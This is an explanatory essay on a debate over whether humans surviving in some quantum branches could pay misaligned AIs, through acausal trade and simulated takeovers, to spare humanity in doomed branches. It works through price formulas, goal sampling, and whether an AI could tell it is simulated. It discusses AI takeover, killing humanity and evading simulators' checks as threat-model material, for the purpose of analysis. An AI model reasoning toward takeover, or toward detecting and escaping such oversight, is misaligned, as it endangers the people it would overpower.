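The ratio (1 − *s*)/*s*, where *s* is the surviving branches' share of the total weight, is an exchange rate. If surviving and doomed branches have equal weight, the rate is 1, and any offer larger than the AI's loss is enough. If the surviving branches have 10% of the weight, the rate is 9, so survivors must give up nine planets for each planet spared, and an offer of ten is more than enough. If they have only 1%, they must give up 99. An offer of ten planets for one is sufficient only when *s* is at least one eleventh.

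Soares proposed nearly the same test in the comments on Matolcsi's post. He wrote that if humans survive in 1/*X* of reality and offer 1/*Y* of their universe, their offer is worth something to the AI as long as 1/(*XY*) of a universe is more than the AI would lose by preserving the humans. In the notation above, *sf* must exceed *c*. This differs from the earlier condition only by the factor 1 − *s*, which is close to 1 when survival is rare.

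Ryan Greenblatt, who argued at length with Soares in the thread, worked through a case with two universes of equal weight. The AI gives up less than a hundred-millionth of its own universe to spare humanity and gets a millionth of the other in return. That is at least a hundred times the minimum needed to compensate it. Greenblatt chose a generous amount so that nobody would argue about whether it was enough.

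The formula depends on several assumptions, and relaxing some of them changes the price in a simple way:

- *Equal resources in each branch.* If a surviving branch held *k* times as much as a doomed one, survivors could pay a fraction *k* times smaller. Matolcsi suggests simulating worlds with a smaller universe than the real one, so that an AI suspects that its simulators are vastly richer than it could ever be. One commenter doubted that this would help, expecting that places with more weight would simply cost more.
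- *No transaction costs.* The formula ignores what it takes to run the simulations, and to work out what the AI wants. Matolcsi thinks that running them would take little compared with the payments.
- *Reliable prediction.* The AI has to be sure that survivors will pay, and survivors must pay only the AIs that spare their humans. One commenter guessed that a young AI might put the chance of payment at one half, in which case the price doubles.
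- *Suitable AIs.* The AIs have linear values and are updateless, or at least want paperclips in every branch. The formula also treats them all as paperclippers, although actual misaligned AIs would have many different goals.

Survivors can't give more than all their resources, so *f* is at most 1. Setting *f* to 1 and solving for *s* gives *s* = *c*/(1 + *c*), which is almost exactly *c* when *c* is small. Survivors therefore have too little to offer roughly when their branches' share of the weight falls below the share of its resources that each AI must give up.

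### A planet or a year's delay

How much an AI gives up by sparing humanity depends on what it would otherwise do with the Earth. If it loses only the use of the planet, the amount is tiny. Soares estimated that if humanity were 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success, survivors would struggle to obtain a single star for the losers, even if they offered all their matter in exchange. In the formula, this corresponds to a *c* of about 2⁻⁷⁵, or 2.6 × 10⁻²³, for one star. That figure is an upper limit for the Earth, since a planet should be worth less than a star.

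Matolcsi thinks the larger loss may come from delay. The fastest way for an AI to start expanding might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that had to work around the humans would launch its probes later. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that, because the universe is expanding, each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Each year's loss is about one part in five billion of the reachable universe.

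Alien civilisations might also be expanding towards the Earth and claiming space that the AI would have reached first. Matolcsi argues that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise somebody would already have conquered the Earth. He concludes that a year's delay loses the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. That maximum is still vastly more than a planet, and on these figures it is several hundred trillion times the resources of a star.

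The table gives the fraction of their resources that survivors would have to pay.

| Surviving share of the weight (*s*) | To save one star (*c* = 2⁻⁷⁵) | To make up for a year's delay (*c* = 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 × 10⁻²² (nine stars) | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One in a billion | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ (a billion stars) | 10 (impossible) |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | 1 (everything) | 4 × 10¹⁴ (impossible) |

If the surviving share is 10%, survivors can trade for either a star or a year's delay with resources they would hardly notice. If it is one in a billion, they would have to give up a billion stars for one star, which is still a negligible part of the reachable universe, but they would need ten universes to compensate for a year's delay.

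At a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, survivors have to give up everything they own in exchange for one star. The last two results depend heavily on rough estimates. In his 2022 post, Soares estimated that a star system is 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, which would reduce the share in the bottom row from everything to about 4%. If no aliens are competing for space, Ord's figure implies that the year's delay loses 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe, so survivors with a billionth of the weight could make up for it with a fifth of what they own.

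Matolcsi thinks humanity could compensate an AI for the delay. He would have the simulators find out how much a particular AI expected to lose and promise it significantly more, and he thinks people could quite easily raise a ten-millionth of humanity's resources for this. That is again ten times the AI's loss, so it too is enough only if *s* is at least one eleventh. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, he calculates, 80 of them could contribute a hundred-millionth of it, which would be enough if surviving and doomed branches had equal weight. He allows that more people would have to contribute if survival was less likely. At a surviving share of 10%, it would take about 720.

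The delay may matter less than this. A careful AI might spend a long time making sure its successors shared its goals before launching probes it could no longer control, and it could build its first factories on Mars in the meantime. Some AIs might not care much about the last few galaxies at the edge of the reachable universe.

But a year's delay might be only part of what an AI gives up. One commenter, who agreed with most of the post, estimated that it would take between a billionth and a ten-millionth of all resources to keep an AI that already had nearly complete control from killing people. Changing how an AI takes over would require much more, as would delaying one that faced strong competition from other AIs or preferred to have things sooner. Another commenter pointed out that each additional year gives somebody a chance to build a rival AI. Matolcsi agrees that a takeover could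 be very violent and that his proposed trade wouldn't prevent that, but he doesn't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would help an AI win.

Another exchange in the thread concerned what an AI would give up by sparing humanity. People often measure this by the sunlight that falls on the Earth, but an AI has no use for all of that light until late in its expansion. Most of the loss comes earlier, from keeping people alive while the AI is still gaining strength. An AI could avoid most of this loss by killing everyone and storing scans of their brains, but Matolcsi would offer much less for that, because he wants people to stay physically alive. It seems that payments on the scale he suggests could persuade an AI to show restraint after it had won, but might not be enough to affect what it did while it was winning.

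### Whether the number of simulations matters

The formula contains no term for the number of simulations, although Matolcsi's scheme appears to depend on having many of them. In one of his examples, half of all civilisations succeed at alignment, and each of these runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. For every two civilisations there is one real takeover and two simulated ones, so an AI that has just taken over should give itself a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation.

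Suppose the humans have 20 planets to give away in each surviving branch. If they run two simulations and give the AI ten planets for each, the AI has a two-thirds chance of gaining ten planets and a one-third chance of losing one, so its expected gain is 20 times its expected loss. If they run one simulation and give all 20 planets for it, the AI's chance of being in a simulation falls to one half, but the reward doubles, so the ratio is still 20. If they run 20 simulations and give one planet for each, the AI can be about 95% sure it is in a simulation, and the ratio is again 20.

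An AI with linear values therefore responds to the total number of planets it is given and to the weight of the branches that give them. Matolcsi says that if humanity's chances turned out to have been low, survivors should run more simulations to compensate. This would work, but only because each additional simulation adds another ten planets to the total.

Soares made the same point with a more extreme case, in which humans survive in one branch in a billion and run a trillion simulations there. An AI that counted copies would conclude that the odds were a thousand to one that it was in a simulation. Yet if it gave up its whole universe for a reward in that billionth of reality, it would end up with far fewer paperclips, even if the humans gave it everything they had. Soares had at first misread the proposal as asking for the whole universe, and he withdrew that part of his criticism when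 Greenblatt corrected him. He maintained that the argument did not depend on the simulations or their number. Another commenter called them mostly a distraction and thought the remaining idea was that trading with the AI across branches might secure a planet in doomed worlds.

Matolcsi accepted that the number of simulations wouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner with linear values. But an AI that has only just taken over its world may not reason that way. It might follow causal decision theory and ignore other branches, while still taking seriously the possibility that its own world is a simulation. A million simulations with ten planets each would persuade such an AI more than a single one with ten million planets. The AI would receive the same total number of planets either way, and Matolcsi expects the simulations themselves to require few resources, so he sees no reason not to run a million.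 He also thought it about 50% likely that survivors would need some kind of simulations anyway, to learn what misaligned AIs tend to want and which would leave humans alive.

Soares objected that if the scheme needs an AI that reasons badly in one particular way, then all the difficulty is in getting such an AI. This seems a good reason not to depend on the simulations. It is a weaker reason to leave them out, because they add little to the resources the trade requires and might influence some AIs that a plain trade would not.

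### Why a weak party can buy only a small share

A misaligned AI could run simulations too. One commenter imagined that an AI that had wiped out humanity would simulate young AIs on the verge of taking over, to reassure its past self that it could safely pursue its goals. The AI would need far fewer simulations than the humans would, because it wins in far more branches.

Let *p* be humanity's chance of winning. If the humans run *n* simulations in each branch where they win, the AI can run *np*/*p*′ simulations in each of its own branches to lower its past self's credence that it is in a human simulation to about *p*′. If *p* is one in a million, a million human simulations per branch would have about as much weight as the real takeovers, and the AI would need only about a hundred per branch to lower the credence to 1%. The commenter estimated that humans would have to spend resources on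 the order of *c*/*p* to overcome this, the same amount as before with *p* in place of *s*.

Matolcsi answered that running the simulations takes relatively few resources, but that to change a young AI's decision, the older AI would also have to reward the copies that did what it wanted, and offer them better rewards than humanity does. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI with linear values wouldn't give up two planets to gain one.

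The reply is a good one when the AI is a paperclipper, because a simulation that offers no reward adds nothing to either side of the AI's calculation. If the AI rewards its own copies with paperclips, it has only moved paperclips from one place to another. Counter-simulations could still sway an AI that is influenced by the number of simulations alone, but Matolcsi already wanted a large number of simulations for such AIs.

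The commenter also doubted that such an arms race would happen, since a paperclipper with a good decision theory would ignore the number of simulations on both sides. It would instead consider how likely it was to win and how many paperclips the humans would give it if they won. The commenter compared this to an ordinary negotiation. Alice and Bob both want a chocolate pie, and both know that Alice would win a fight for it with probability 1 − *p*. They may settle without fighting, but Bob will get only a small piece, roughly proportional to *p*, his chance of winning. Simulating Alice many times in the worlds where Bob wins doesn't make his piece bigger. If a share of that size is enough to keep humanity alive for a year but not for a billion years, humanity gets only a year. The commenter saw no particular reason to expect a year, a billion years or an hour.

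The price formula has the same limit. If survivors trade away everything they own, the most each AI will give up is *s*/(1 − *s*) of its universe, which is close to *s* when *s* is small. If the surviving share *s* is 10%, they could get at most a ninth of each doomed universe, and they would have nothing left for themselves. If they trade only a ten-millionth of their resources, they can get about a hundred-millionth of each doomed universe.

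Matolcsi and Greenblatt both accepted the limit but denied that it ruled out the trade. Matolcsi wanted only to use some of humanity's share to save others. Greenblatt thought a hundred-millionth of expected resources should be enough to keep humans from being killed, so *p* could be quite small. The commenter's argument does rule out using simulations to get a large part of the universe from a much stronger party. But humanity could still get a token share if the surviving branches have enough weight to offer enough in return for it.

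## Paying the right AI for the right civilisation

The price formula treats every misaligned AI as a paperclipper, but paperclips are worth nothing to an AI that wants gold. Soares raised this problem in the comments on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He wrote that if humans survive in 1% of branches, the other 99% will be split among different AIs: paperclippers might own 1%, builders of giant gold obelisks another 1%, and so on. Survivors would have many kinds of AI to pay, and they would struggle to work out which AIs had killed the humans in other branches.

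Soares allowed that survivors might devote resources to a mixture of the goals that human-built AIs plausibly have, in exchange for an asteroid for humans in many branches. He thought this looked "pretty dicey" because it required low transaction costs, steeply diminishing returns on the survivors' side, and enough visibility between the branches.

Matolcsi thinks the objection doesn't apply to simulations, because survivors who simulate a takeover can see which AI they have created and reward it with what it values. He gives a different answer for trades without simulations in a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, where he adds that he is a little worried he got it wrong.

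### How the variety of goals drops out of the price

If survivors can sample fairly accurately from the goals of the misaligned AIs that humans might build, they would give resources to each goal about as often as it occurs among the AIs that took over. Matolcsi thinks such sampling would be easy for a civilisation that could simulate how these AIs come about. AIs with a rare goal would receive little, but they would also give up little in total, because there would be few of them.

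The price formula can be extended to show this. As before, *s* is the surviving branches' share of the weight, and *c* and *f* are the fractions that AIs give up and survivors pay. Now let *w* be the share of the doomed branches held by AIs with a particular goal, and *a* the share of the payments that survivors make in that goal. By sparing their humans, these AIs lose (1 − *s*)*wc* and gain *sfa*. The trade is worthwhile for them when

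*f* ≥ *c* × (1 − *s*)/*s* × *w*/*a*

If the sampling is accurate, *a* equals *w* and the last factor is 1. The price is then the same as in a multiverse where every misaligned AI is a paperclipper, so it doesn't depend on the number of different goals.

In this example, there are three kinds of AI, and the surviving branches have 10% of the weight. Each AI gives up one planet, and each surviving civilisation gives ten. The table weights each planet by the weight of the branch it is in.

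| What the AI wants | Share of doomed branches | Planets given up | Planets received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Gold obelisks | 40% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Corkscrews | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

All three kinds of AI get back a ninth more than they give up, so all three should spare their humans. Each surviving civilisation could use five of its ten planets for paperclips, four for obelisks and one for corkscrews, or it could use a quantum device to pick one goal with those probabilities and spend all ten planets on it. AIs with linear values would value both arrangements equally.

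The quantum device matters when AIs could have too many different goals for one civilisation to trade with them all. One commenter supposed that it takes 100 bits to specify what an AI wants. Survivors would then need 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) simulations and ten planets for each, but by the commenter's own estimate the observable universe has enough matter for at most about 10³⁰ Earths. Matolcsi replied that each civilisation can spin a "big quantum wheel" and trade only with the AI that comes up. A particular AI arises in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the doomed branches, by weight, and receives its planets in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the surviving ones, so the two fractions cancel. Another commenter thought the trade should work even without many worlds, as long as the AI was roughly updateless and assigned reasonable probabilities to the worlds that might have existed.

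### Goals that survivors underpay or leave out

Suppose that survivors misjudge the proportions and make 60% of their payments in paperclips, 38% in obelisks and only 2% in corkscrews. The paperclip and obelisk AIs still receive more than they give up, but the corkscrew AIs give up 0.09 planets and receive only 0.02. For them *w*/*a* is 5, so survivors would have to pay 45 planets for each one spared, instead of the nine needed with accurate sampling. If survivors pay only ten, the corkscrew AIs refuse, and the humans in their branches die while those in the other branches live. If survivors overlook corkscrews altogether, *a* is zero and no payment is large enough to persuade the corkscrew AIs.

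This assumes the corkscrew AIs know about the mistake. An AI has to act on its own estimate of what survivors will pay. If it can't tell whether they will overpay or underpay AIs with its goal, and the errors balance on average, it should expect the same payment as under accurate sampling and accept the deal. Matolcsi saw no reason a young AI would know the real distribution of AI goals better than the superintelligent advisers of a civilisation spread across many galaxies.

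Some omissions would be deliberate, though, and an AI could easily foresee them. Matolcsi wouldn't mind giving ten planets to an AI that wanted to fill them with rats on heroin. But an AI trained on human data might have strong preferences about what happens to people or other sentient beings, and giving it what it wants could be an atrocity. He would try to negotiate. If an AI most enjoyed hunting foxes, he might offer it 30 planets on condition that it hunted robot foxes, which it would enjoy less. Other AIs might care about the particular humans in their own world, and lose interest on learning that they were actors. Where no compromise is possible, the AI can work out that it has nothing to gain and may destroy the Earth anyway. Matolcsi thought this more likely than several other ways his plan could fail.

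### Plausible civilisations and actual ones

Survivors' mistakes in modelling AIs might also cancel out. In a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, avturchin imagined trying to resurrect a particular person from a file of quantum random numbers. Any one attempt would almost certainly fail, but a vast number of copies of the experimenter are making the same attempt in other branches, and together they should produce about one correct copy. Similarly, a wrong model of one AI would be a correct model of somebody else's. The only thing that would matter is the chance of building an aligned AI, which avturchin put at 10%, give or take an order of magnitude, and survivors could give ten planets of paperclips for each planet of humans.

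This works if every wrong model matches some actual civilisation. Soares's stronger objection is that almost none of them would. Survivors can't look into other branches, so they have to sample from the civilisations that plausibly died, and he thinks nearly all of those have almost no weight in physics. He compared the actual civilisations to thin, wiggly curves drawn all over a disk. It is much harder to pick only points on the curves than to pick random points on the disk.

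He also used the example of a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has been bouncing around for 13 billion years. Someone who measures its temperature and pressure can easily describe a plausible arrangement of the particles. But hardly any of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Finding the ones that do might take about as much computation as simulating the gas from the start. Survivors would face a similar task if they wanted to know which human civilisations had really existed and fallen.

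Soares measured the difficulty in bits of entropy. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and *k* bits correspond to 2^*k* equally likely possibilities. A surplus bit is a bit of uncertainty that survivors have beyond what physics leaves open. If physics spreads the doomed weight evenly over a thousand civilisations, and survivors spread their payments evenly over those thousand and a thousand others, survivors have one surplus bit, and half of what they pay goes to AIs that never took over. Each further surplus bit halves the share that reaches AIs that did. In the formula, *w*/*a* is 2^*N* for *N* surplus bits, so the price doubles with every bit.

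Soares's best guess was that distant human survivors would still have at least 50 surplus bits, even if they spent the resources of whole stars on the question. Fifty surplus bits would multiply the price by about 10¹⁵. He considered 50 very generous to the survivors and thought they could easily have 1,000, which would multiply the price by about 10³⁰¹. The table shows the fraction of their resources that survivors would have to pay for one star, again taking a star as 2⁻⁷⁵ of a universe.

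| Surplus bits | Surviving share 10% | Surviving share one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻²² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 50 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 30 (impossible) |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁷⁹ (impossible) | 3 × 10²⁸⁷ (impossible) |

Soares said that if one in a billion of humanity's cousin branches survived and had 50 surplus bits, they couldn't buy a star, unless he had made an arithmetic error. The table gives the same result. If 10% survived, also with 50 bits, they could buy a star but not a year's delay, which would take about 100 million universes. With 1,000 bits, the surviving share hardly matters, because survivors couldn't buy a single atom.

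### Whether an AI could tell that it was real

Matolcsi asked how the objection was supposed to apply to simulations. He imagined a universe with only two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One of them is real, and aliens are simulating the other. Both AIs know this, but neither knows whether it is the real one. The simulated AI receives ten planets if it gives one up, while the real one receives nothing for doing the same. Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet, since each is equally likely to gain ten or lose one. The real AI would then spare its humans even though the aliens had never worked out what it wanted.

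Soares answered that the example avoided the difficulty by assuming that the two AIs had comparable weight. For an AI that gives probability *p* to being in a real, high-weight branch, he put the probability of being in a simulation at about *p* × 2^−*N*, where *N* is the entropy of the distribution the simulators draw from. The factor of 2^−*N* arises because the AI's world is only one of the 2^*N* that the simulators might have chosen to run. To make up for this, they would have to simulate exponentially many AIs, and they could not give ten planets to each.

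Matolcsi replied that the AI would be just as unsure about which worlds physics produces. It might notice that gravity on its planet is 9.8 m/s², that the local intelligent species has two eyes, and that its maker is called Sam Altman. These details are equally surprising in a simulation and in reality to an AI that doesn't know which combinations really occur. The factor of 2^−*N* therefore applies to both possibilities and doesn't change the odds between them.

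A commenter called dxu objected on the basis of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more probability to shorter programs among all those that could have generated the observations. dxu argued that a program that places the AI in a simulation should be longer than one that simply finds it in a branch, because it has to find a branch with an advanced civilisation and then find the simulation there. Matolcsi thought the lengths would be about equal, since both programs have to specify a branch, a planet, and a time and place on it, and in the simulation case the planet has a server running on it. Soares sided with dxu, because the simulators have 2^*N* simulations to choose from and it takes *N* extra bits to specify which one they ran.

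Soares also thought that an AI in orderly surroundings should conclude that those surroundings have a simple physical explanation. Imaginary AIs that reasoned the same way would be mistaken, but they don't exist, so nobody is misled. He admitted that this was an inelegant trick, and that there is still no theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should handle such hypotheses.

### What Soares withdrew

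By this point Matolcsi was frustrated enough to offer a $100 bet, to be settled by judges they both trusted. Soares agreed to bet that a majority of three judges would side with him about the two AIs. They began working out the terms in private, but before any judge saw the question, Soares changed his mind and said so in the thread.

Soares conceded that survivors' uncertainty need not reduce the physical weight of what they build, because the simulation they actually run takes place in a branch with plenty of weight, however many candidates they have in mind. They might not even have to guess. If other species evolved in their region of space, the survivors could stay hidden, wait until one of those species was about to release a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample. Such species might not exist, and hiding might take a lot of resources, but Soares accepted that the worlds where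 such species exist and hiding is practical were enough for Matolcsi's argument to work. The surplus entropy in those worlds would be close to zero, so his guess of 50 or more bits was wrong.

He also conceded, more broadly, that even if survivors' uncertainty is huge, misaligned AIs should accept the trade as long as the simulations are convincing and the AIs can't predict any difference between the goals of real and simulated AIs. Accepting gives them control of more of reality collectively, so each AI can expect to control more as long as it can't tell whether it is real or simulated. He had earlier claimed that simulators would be in trouble because they couldn't concentrate on sufficiently real AIs, and he now called that claim "straightforwardly incorrect".

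The surplus bits can stop mattering if an AI can't tell whether its goal is one that occurs in real takeovers. Suppose survivors consider eight goals equally likely, but only two of them ever occur, equally often. That makes two surplus bits. With a surviving share of 10% and payments of ten planets, each of the eight goals receives 0.125 planets by weight, while AIs with either of the real goals give up 0.45. An AI that knew its goal was one of those two would refuse, and the price would rise from nine planets to 36. An AI that couldn't tell would give its goal a one-in-four chance of being real. Its expected loss would be a quarter of 0.45, or about 0.11, which is less than the 0.125 its goal receives, so it should accept, and the price would return to nine planets.

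Soares still held that the arrangement amounts to the AI selling humans to nearby aliens, so people should expect any future they get to be weird rather than nice. He considered the hiding unnecessary, because the aliens could openly buy the AI's makers from it. But he no longer thought that aliens acting out of contractual obligation would be only a tiny share of the buyers. Matolcsi still wanted to run some staged simulations as well, to give an AI a reason to behave well even if it eventually learned that there were no friendly aliens within its reach.

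### Whether he should have withdrawn it

Another commenter thought Soares had conceded too much. If survivors' beliefs are spread over a vast range of histories, most of those histories occur nowhere in the quantum multiverse, so a simulation drawn from those beliefs would almost certainly differ from anything physics produces. An ideal Solomonoff reasoner should therefore expect that its surroundings would probably look noticeably wrong if it were in a simulation. If they look right, it can rule out nearly all the simulations. In the extreme case, its exact surroundings occur in one real branch and in no simulation, so it correctly concludes that it is real and has no reason to pay.

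The commenter acknowledged that the argument requires an AI to tell a perfect simulation from a very good one, which no actual AI could do. It was unclear how much of the argument would apply to a limited mind, and the commenter was open to hearing why it failed.

A reply in the thread agreed that the entropy argument makes it hard to convince a superintelligence that it might be in an early, real world when it isn't, even if the simulators are also superintelligent. The simulators could interfere with the AI's internal checks, but that would strain the trade and come close to a threat. If they can't fool the AI, they can buy far less. The reply still considered the point moot, because survivors could use real aliens and their AIs, whose worlds are as physical as any other.

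Much therefore depends on when the AI decides. Matolcsi's scheme requires it to commit while it is young, when it would have trouble comparing its world with everything that physics might have produced. A mature superintelligence might be able to make the comparison and discover that survivors had mostly paid for goals that no real AI has. The surplus bits would then count against the trade again, unless the AI was updateless about that discovery too.

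## Whether surviving humans would choose to pay

Survivors who have enough resources to trade and know which AIs to trade with might still prefer to keep their planets, and Soares guessed that they would. When a commenter on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* suggested a trade between branches, Soares asked why survivors would exchange half a universe of paperclips for half a universe of "Fun", his word for whatever makes lives worth living. He argued that they could get as much Fun by using their own half-universe for it, without the transaction costs. He also guessed that one big universe is more than twice as Fun as two small ones, because two people can have more fun in the same room than alone in separate rooms.

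Even without that last guess, someone who values every planet equally loses from the trade. The trade therefore requires buyers who would rather save one inhabited planet in a doomed branch than keep several spare planets in their own.

### Values that level off

One commenter thought Soares's guess about big universes was "astronomically wrong", because a tiny fraction of a universe-shard would nearly satisfy the commenter's own values. The commenter preferred company to solitude, but thought the benefit of meeting more people falls off quickly beyond Dunbar's number, the 150 or so stable relationships one person can maintain. On this view, two rooms with a trillion people each are virtually as good as one room with two trillion. The commenter would gladly take a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, loved ones included, over a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of anything at all.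 Someone who valued lives linearly would take the gamble if the prize was more than 10 billion equally good lives.

Another participant objected that enjoying someone's company is different from thinking it good that they exist. People care about strangers on the other side of the Earth whom they will never meet. The participant imagined a universe of two planets with no spaceships, where someone on the other planet is tortured for thousands of years, and said they would strongly want the torture to stop even if they could never affect it or learn about it.

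The commenter replied that a person can care about everyone impartially and still value each additional life less than the last. But the commenter also admitted caring only about things with some causal connection to their own life, and thought most people were similar. Almost every culture has put family and neighbours ahead of strangers, and even most effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, help strangers only up to a point. Someone with a button that could save the torture victim would have a reason to press it, because the button causally connects them to the victim. But nobody can think in detail about an unlimited number of people, so a button that saves a million is worth almost the same as one that saves a billion.

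This matters for the trade because a survivor who valued only their own experiences would not pay. Their life is already safe, and they will never meet anyone from a doomed branch. The commenter's view, however, counts logical connections as well as physical ones, so a payment that an AI in another branch can predict would presumably work like the button.

A numerical example shows which values would lead survivors to accept the trade. Suppose that surviving branches have 10% of the weight and that humans hold a million planets in each. If humans give up ten planets in each surviving branch, the AIs will leave them one planet in each doomed branch, where they would otherwise have none. The table compares three survivors who assign different values to a branch with *x* planets and then add up those values across branches, weighted by branch weight.

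| Value of a branch with *x* planets | Loss in surviving branches | Gain in doomed branches |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² (more than doubles when *x* doubles) | about 2,000,000 | 0.9 |
| *x* (linear) | 1 | 0.9 |
| *x*/(*x* + 1) (levels off near 1) | 10⁻¹² | 0.45 |

The survivor in the top row, whose values are of the kind Soares describes, loses enormously by paying. The survivor with linear values loses slightly. Only the survivor whose values level off should pay, because their gain is about 450 billion times their loss.

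But this survivor accepts the trade only if their values level off with the number of human planets within each branch. If their values instead level off with the weighted total across all branches, the survivor refuses however sharply they level off, because the trade reduces that total from 100,000 to 99,999.9.

Several commenters on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* raised versions of this difficulty. Someone who wants at least one Earth society to continue already has one in the surviving branches, and someone who wants many could create more in their own branch. One commenter suggested asking the AIs only to kill everyone painlessly and instantly, after which humans in surviving branches could simulate the same people themselves. Another thought it would be much easier to recreate the Earth as a reserve in a surviving branch than to prevent extinction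 in a doomed one.

Matolcsi conceded that such arguments were probably right and had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. But he pictured his moral views as a parliament of factions, and the factions that simply want the Earth to survive in the normal way held far more than one hundred-millionth of the seats. Greenblatt agreed that this preference was somewhat crazy and incoherent, given how many happy simulated lives the same galaxies could support. He was predicting that people would probably pay, not arguing that they should.

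### A minority that pays by itself

The trade doesn't need everyone's support. Matolcsi observes that many people find it obvious that saving the Earth in a doomed branch is worth a few unused planets. These people could give up some of their own resources without consulting the total utilitarians. At a surviving share of 10%, 720 people could make up for a year's delay by giving up everything they owned. If 1% of the people now alive took part instead, each would give up only about nine millionths of their share.

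For this to work, survivors must still disagree about values, and individuals must control resources. Matolcsi thought some of Soares's comments implied that everyone would converge on one set of values after enough reflection. He replied that a future in which no small faction disagreed with total utilitarianism, or in which dissenters weren't allowed to act on their values, did not sound very "Glorious". That is a reason to hope for diversity, but it doesn't show that diversity will last. If a single institution came to own the universe and maximised total wellbeing, the minority would have no resources to trade.

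Matolcsi also accused Soares and Yudkowsky of inconsistency. They warn people that AI will probably kill their children. He thought that if they would refuse to spend a billionth of humanity's future resources on saving those children, they should admit that they mainly care about filling the cosmos with good things. One commenter answered that a person could win any argument by promising to spend their share of the multiverse on making their claim true, but granted that not dying was a more reasonable thing to spend it on than most.

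### Whether people today can bind their successors

Matolcsi doubted that he would still be willing to give up part of the universe once he was safe. When he wrote, he was afraid that AI would kill everyone he loves, and giving up a small fraction of the universe to prevent this seemed obviously worthwhile. But if he and his friends survived, he might be asked a million years later to give up ten "juicy planets" for a strange trade that no longer seemed worthwhile. He wanted to commit in advance, which he described as his current self yelling at his future self to rescue the others anyway.

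A commenter replied that nothing people do today would bind them after the transition to advanced AI. The commenter compared this to a child yelling at his future self to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and said the adult would ignore him. Someone else had known a few adults who made such promises to themselves, but agreed that most would not follow through.

Matolcsi accepted that the commitment wasn't binding and changed the child's request. He thought that a child who solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures would usually do it as a rich adult. For a billionaire, that would be $10. But the commenter doubted that future people would feel they owed their former selves anything. Money is also a misleading comparison, because a rich person soon runs out of good uses for more of it, while a utilitarian can turn every galaxy into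 happy lives. Matolcsi uses Ord's estimate that the reachable universe has about 15 billion galaxies, so a hundred-millionth of it is about 150 galaxies.

Another participant asked about the commenter's earlier endorsement of updateless decision theory, which seems to require keeping such promises. The commenter replied that he no longer fully endorsed the theory, though it still seemed better than any specific alternative. If his future self followed it, he would do so because he then thought it right, not because an earlier self had promised. He did say that people might bind the future by building the theory into AIs, which might then never abandon it, but he opposed this even more strongly.

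Soares thought the talk of commitments rested on a misunderstanding of logical decision theory. He used Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. When Soares imagines standing at the cash machine and not paying, he imagines dying in the desert, and he would pay for that reason rather than because of a commitment. Similarly, he expected some competent civilisations to look for the points where their own history could have gone wrong and pay to rescue those branches, because they don't regard their own branch as the only real one and prefer a multiverse in which everyone lives and is a little poorer.

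This is more generous than his remarks about Fun, but it concerns civilisations that survive in most of their branches and need to give up only a little. He suspected that humanity's survivors would have to give up almost everything and would not find the trade worthwhile.

According to Soares, a promise adds nothing for people who already reason well and care about the other branches. A commenter who agreed with most of Matolcsi's post thought promises mattered only in a narrow case, for people who care less about other branches than about their own and who follow evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. The commenter reasoned that someone who cares as much about other branches as about their own can pay later, an updateless agent will pay without having promised, and a causal decision theorist has no interest in influencing distant strangers to make similar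 promises. Matolcsi is close to the narrow case, since he expects his concern for the doomed branches to fade once he is safe.

### The danger of promising too much

Buck, another commenter, advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the scheme after the transition, and to carry it out if it still seemed good. He wrote that acausal trade could be "really scary" and that making unnecessarily strong commitments was a mistake. Matolcsi took the danger to be blackmail, since others might find ways to exploit someone they know will pay regardless of what that person later learns.

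But Matolcsi didn't want to promise only to think carefully, because a future self with nothing at stake might do so and decide that he was a total utilitarian after all. He settled on a compromise, promising that if humanity wins and he is alive, he will remember how frightening it was not to know. He will argue for the scheme, and if necessary spend a significant part of his own resources on it, as long as no unforeseen objection has emerged and the only loss is a small fraction of the universe. He invited others to make similarly vague promises.

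Waiting can also remove the chance to make a deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses the common view that people should put off long-lasting agreements until they have had time to reflect. Some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share the same uncertainty, so the opportunity disappears once they learn the outcome. Deals between branches have the same problem, because a survivor who cares only about their own branch can see that they will never need the deal.

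### What an AI would have to guess

The commenter who guessed that a young AI would put the chance of payment at one half thought it would still accept the deal without a binding commitment. If the AI thinks survivors will pay with probability *π*, the price in the formula is multiplied by 1/*π*. If *π* is one in a thousand, survivors with 10% of the weight must spend 9 × 10⁻⁵ of their resources to make up for a year's delay. Together they could provide this, though a small minority might struggle to.

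If the AI's guess stays at one half whatever survivors do, the problem is worse, because survivors have no reason to pay. They would be in the position of the boxed AI in Soares's story, whose release did not depend on its honesty. An AI that understood this would expect survivors to keep their planets, so it would lower its guess.

Avoiding this requires the AI's estimate to depend at least slightly on what survivors would actually do. How strong that dependence must be varies with the survivors' values. The survivor in the table whose values level off should pay if doing so raises the chance that the AIs spare their humans by more than about two in a trillion. The linear survivor should not pay even if the estimate depends perfectly on their choice.

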